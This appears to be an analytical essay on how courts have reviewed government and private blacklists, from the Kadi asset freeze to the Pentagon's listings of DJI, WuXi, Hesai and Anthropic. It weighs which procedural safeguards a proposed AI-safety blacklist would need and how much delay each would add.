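In October 2001 a UN Security Council committee listed Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as an associate of al-Qaeda, and the EU froze his assets, but nobody showed him the evidence. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the freeze as it applied to him, because he could not answer the case against him and no court could check it. The court gave the EU three months to fix these faults. The European Commission sent Kadi a summary of the reasons, read his reply and kept him on the list. He sued again and won, and the Court of Justice upheld that result in 2013.

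Under the 2013 judgment, the EU must give a listed person its reasons and examine the reply carefully. If the person sues, the EU must show that at least one reason is specific and supported by facts. Most of the reasons given to Kadi were specific enough, but the EU had no evidence for any of them. The UN had delisted him before the judgment, after a review by its Ombudsperson. The dispute took almost twelve years, which would ruin most cloud companies even if they won.

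### Four challenges to the Pentagon's list

In January 2021, the US Defense Department named the phone maker Xiaomi on an earlier version of its list of "Chinese military companies", shortly before a presidential order would have barred Americans from buying the company's shares. The department relied on Xiaomi's investments in 5G and AI and on a state award to its founder, which hundreds of other entrepreneurs had also received. A federal judge found this evidence far too weak and granted an injunction in March. In May, the department agreed to remove Xiaomi.

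The drone maker DJI did much worse in August 2026, when the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected three of its four arguments. In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, Judge Garcia (2026) accepted a news article as sufficient evidence that DJI was receiving Chinese state assistance. The article reported that DJI was one of 1,636 recognised "National Enterprise Technology Centers" and that such centres receive subsidies and tax breaks. DJI replied that it had never received any assistance through that status, but it made this claim only in its lawyers' brief.

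DJI also complained of selective listing because the department hadn't named Volkswagen, Nissan and Nokia Bell, which allegedly had the same status and made products with military uses. The court answered that the department had never considered those companies and didn't have to investigate every similar firm before naming one. An American lister that started with foreign cloud companies and never reviewed domestic ones might therefore be hard to challenge as selective. DJI won only on a finding whose entire explanation the department had blacked out. According to Tom's Hardware's *DJI scores a win in fight against US ban*, it stays on the list while a judge examines the classified evidence.

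Changes in the law partly explain why the DJI ruling differed from the Xiaomi ruling. In 2021 the Xiaomi court read "affiliated with" to mean something close to control. In 2024 Congress defined it as "close formal or informal association" and widened other criteria, so the department now has to prove less. But it still has to get its facts right, as the WuXi AppTec case showed a week before the DJI ruling.

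WuXi, a Chinese company that tests and makes drugs for other firms, earned about 70% of its 2025 revenue from American customers. The U.S. Department of Defense listed it in June 2026, partly because a Chinese state arms company supposedly owned 5.32% of it. In *Wuxi Apptec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia explained that the source for that figure actually showed that an investment fund linked to the arms company had put 5.32% of the fund's own money into WuXi shares. WuXi calculated that this stake was worth about $200,000, or 0.001% of the company.

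The department based its other two grounds on drug studies that it described as joint research with institutions linked to China's military. WuXi's laboratories had only processed samples for those studies. The judge observed that the same reasoning would also make the University of Michigan a Chinese military company. He found that all three grounds would probably fail and blocked the listing while the case continued.

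WuXi had met with or written to the department several times before the listing, but it didn't see the internal report until the lawsuit. A hearing is of limited use to a company that doesn't know what it has to rebut. The department's deputy secretary had also told Congress in October 2025 that WuXi belonged on the list, a month before officials met the company to hear its side.

Within weeks of this wrong listing, customers had paused projects, cancelled contracts or moved work to competitors, and one supplier had suspended shipments. Many acted before any law required it, because they held federal contracts or grants and didn't want trouble. The court described losses of millions of dollars a year, which were a small share of the company's billions in revenue but still growing.

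The lidar maker Hesai won on procedure four days after the DJI ruling. Garcia (2026) held in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* that the department should have shown Hesai its unclassified evidence and let it respond before making the listing final. DJI had lost on this point because it argued only that the listing had shut it out of its business, an implausible claim for the world's leading drone maker. Hesai succeeded by arguing that listing automatically disqualified it from certain government contracts.

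Yet the court, citing national security, sent the case back without removing Hesai from the list, and the department had already listed the company again in June. The ruling may still help other companies. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) expects that the department may have to change its procedure.

American judges evidently defer to the department on how much a connection to China matters, but they check whether its sources support its claims. That is a reason to write narrow criteria for an AI blacklist, since courts can catch a misread document but will do little about a criterion so vague that almost any evidence satisfies it.

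### Where persuasion becomes coercion

Many of the lists discussed so far work only if banks, chip sellers or payment companies drop the listed firm. In the United States, the First Amendment limits how officials may get them to do so. In 2015 Thomas Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wrote to Visa and Mastercard demanding that they stop serving Backpage.com, a classified advertising site notorious for prostitution. He hinted that they might face legal liability, and both companies dropped the site within days. In *Backpage v. Dart*, a federal appeals court ordered him to stop. It held that Dart could criticise Backpage but couldn't threaten its suppliers in order to shut down its advertisements. The threats were unlawful even though he had no direct power to regulate the card companies.

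Backpage's chief executive pleaded guilty in 2018 to conspiring to facilitate prostitution and launder money. The rule protects even bad companies, because its purpose is to make officials prove their case in court.

The Supreme Court took the same view in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, had urged banks and insurers to reconsider their ties with the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group. The association alleged that she had also privately offered to go easy on an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. All nine justices agreed that this, if true, was unlawful coercion. In such cases, courts consider the official's tone and power over the listener, whether the listener took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences.

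An American agency can therefore publish inspection results, give its opinion of a provider and ask companies to take both into account. It runs into legal trouble if it privately tells a chip seller that the seller's export licences will go more smoothly once the seller drops a certain customer. To impose a duty on chip sellers, the agency needs a law such as the one behind the Entity List. These cases also concern speech, so they protect some AI firms better than others. A developer or model host can plausibly claim that officials are punishing it for what it publishes, while a cloud company that skips identity checks would find that harder to claim.

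A government list with no legal consequences requires little procedure. In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), police had sent shopkeepers a flyer of "active shoplifters" that included a man no court had convicted. The Supreme Court decided that damage to reputation alone does not trigger the constitutional right to a hearing. An informational government blacklist could therefore harm others as the Pentagon's list harmed WuXi in its first weeks, with fewer safeguards.

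Private listers have no duty to hold hearings, but the companies they list can sue them for defamation. In 2006, the American marketing firm e360 Insight sued Spamhaus, a nonprofit that publishes lists of spam senders. Spamhaus stopped defending itself, and the court awarded e360 $11.7 million by default. An appeals court eventually reduced the award to three dollars, but only after five years of litigation, which a small AI watchdog might not survive.

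What each side must prove depends on where the company sues. In the United States, a company that counts as a public figure must prove that the watchdog knew its statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth. Under English law, once a company has shown serious financial loss, the watchdog must generally prove that its statement was true or rely on another defence. Under either law, a watchdog is safer if it publishes its test record. It can document a statement such as "On 3 May this company rented us 64 chips without asking who we were", and readers can judge whether that is irresponsible.

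### The Pentagon's listing of Anthropic

Early in 2026 the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, which had topped the AI Safety Index in July 2025, in a dispute over military use of its Claude models. Anthropic wanted to keep terms that barred the military from using the models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon demanded access for all lawful uses.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that unless it agreed within three days, he would list it as a supply-chain risk or use emergency powers to compel it to provide its services. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced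 that no military contractor could do *any* business with the company. The four-page memo justifying the listing is dated 2 March.

Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the first designation was unlawful. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had designated the company without first giving it a chance to respond. The memo warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but undisputed evidence showed that the company couldn't access a model once the department had installed it. The day after the designation, the official who wrote the memo emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that Anthropic was entitled to a permanent injunction and to have the designation annulled.

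By contrast, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) ruled for the department on the second designation, by two votes to one. The law behind the first designation concerns sabotage by "an adversary", while the law behind the second covers manipulation by "any person". The majority reasoned that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, that these had sometimes stopped Claude from doing what government users asked, and that the department couldn't be sure it would work as needed. In the majority's view, the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. The second law also lets an agency postpone notice for urgent national security reasons. Anthropic (2026) told the court in its brief that it received the 3 March determination on 19 March.

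As the rulings stand, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and contractors' work for it. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from the government-wide order and from the ban on unrelated business with contractors. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company was weighing its options after the September decision.

The case shows that officials can use a list against a developer for reasons other than carelessness, and that a court may let part of the listing stand. Any customer can refuse a supplier whose terms it dislikes, and even Lin accepted that the department could choose another one. But a listing affects far more than one contract. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the listing, and the company estimated that it could lose billions of dollars in 2026 if the measures remained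 in force. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers later assured the California court that contractors could still use Claude for other work. Hegseth had told contractors the opposite in his announcement.

CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) objects that the September ruling broadens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain. This is especially serious for safety, because if a developer's built-in refusals can count as grounds for listing it, the list gives developers a reason to remove safeguards. If an AI safety blacklist had a criterion such as "untrustworthy", a future official who lost a dispute with a developer could use it in the same way.

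### What safeguards cost in time

Each of these disputes points to a safeguard that might have prevented or shortened it. The delays below are rough estimates for a lister with a few cases at a time:

| Safeguard | Problem it addresses | Delay to a listing |
|---|---|---|
| Published, checkable criteria | Officials listed Anthropic over lack of "trust" | Months before the first listing, then none |
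| Notice with the evidence | WuXi never saw the misread percentage | One or two weeks |
| Time to reply | Hesai couldn't answer new grounds | About 30 days |
| Written reasons | The department blacked out a finding on DJI | A few days |
| Review by an independent body | The EU had no evidence against Kadi | About two months, or none if the listing applies meanwhile |
| Dated way off | Kadi spent eleven years on the UN list | None |

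The estimate for review is realistic if the reviewers treat cases as urgent. WuXi got its injunction 57 days after suing, and Anthropic got a preliminary one in 17, but Hesai waited more than two years for a ruling that left it on the list. An independent panel with a deadline would be much faster than an ordinary appeal. The lister could also give providers a dated way off the list by promising to retest them within, say, 90 days of a reported repair, and to remove the name if it misses that date. This wouldn't slow any listing, but the lister would have to keep enough inspectors to meet the deadline.

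Once the criteria exist, giving a company notice, a chance to reply and reasons for the decision adds about six weeks, and waiting for review brings the total to three or four months. That is short compared with the 17 months between the official visit to Megaspeed and its listing, or with the delay in listing DeepSeek, which had nothing to do with giving the company a hearing.

The main objection to advance notice is that a careless provider will use the time to rebrand, as Stark did when a leak warned it of EU sanctions. The Pentagon similarly argued against Hesai that forewarned companies might spin off assets or conceal their owners. The court didn't accept this as a general excuse. Hesai was publicly traded and already on the list, so the Pentagon couldn't explain what Hesai could hide if warned again.

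Judges accept the argument for acting without warning when the danger is specific. In 1974 the US Supreme Court let officials seize a yacht without warning because its holder could have sailed it away. The Kadi judgment of 2008 likewise allowed the EU to impose an initial asset freeze without warning, provided that it gave its reasons promptly afterwards.

Whether an AI provider gets notice before being listed should depend on what it would have to move. Moving 100,000 chips takes months, so a large cloud company should get full notice. A host with rented servers and a history of changing names could go on the list at once, with a hearing within ten working days, as the EU allows for unsafe airlines in an emergency.

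A lister can also make rebranding less useful by recording a provider's owners, network numbers and hardware before sending the notice. If the law lets the listing follow those assets, a company that takes them over during the notice period goes on the list too. A private watchdog doesn't have this power, but it can publish the old and new names side by side.
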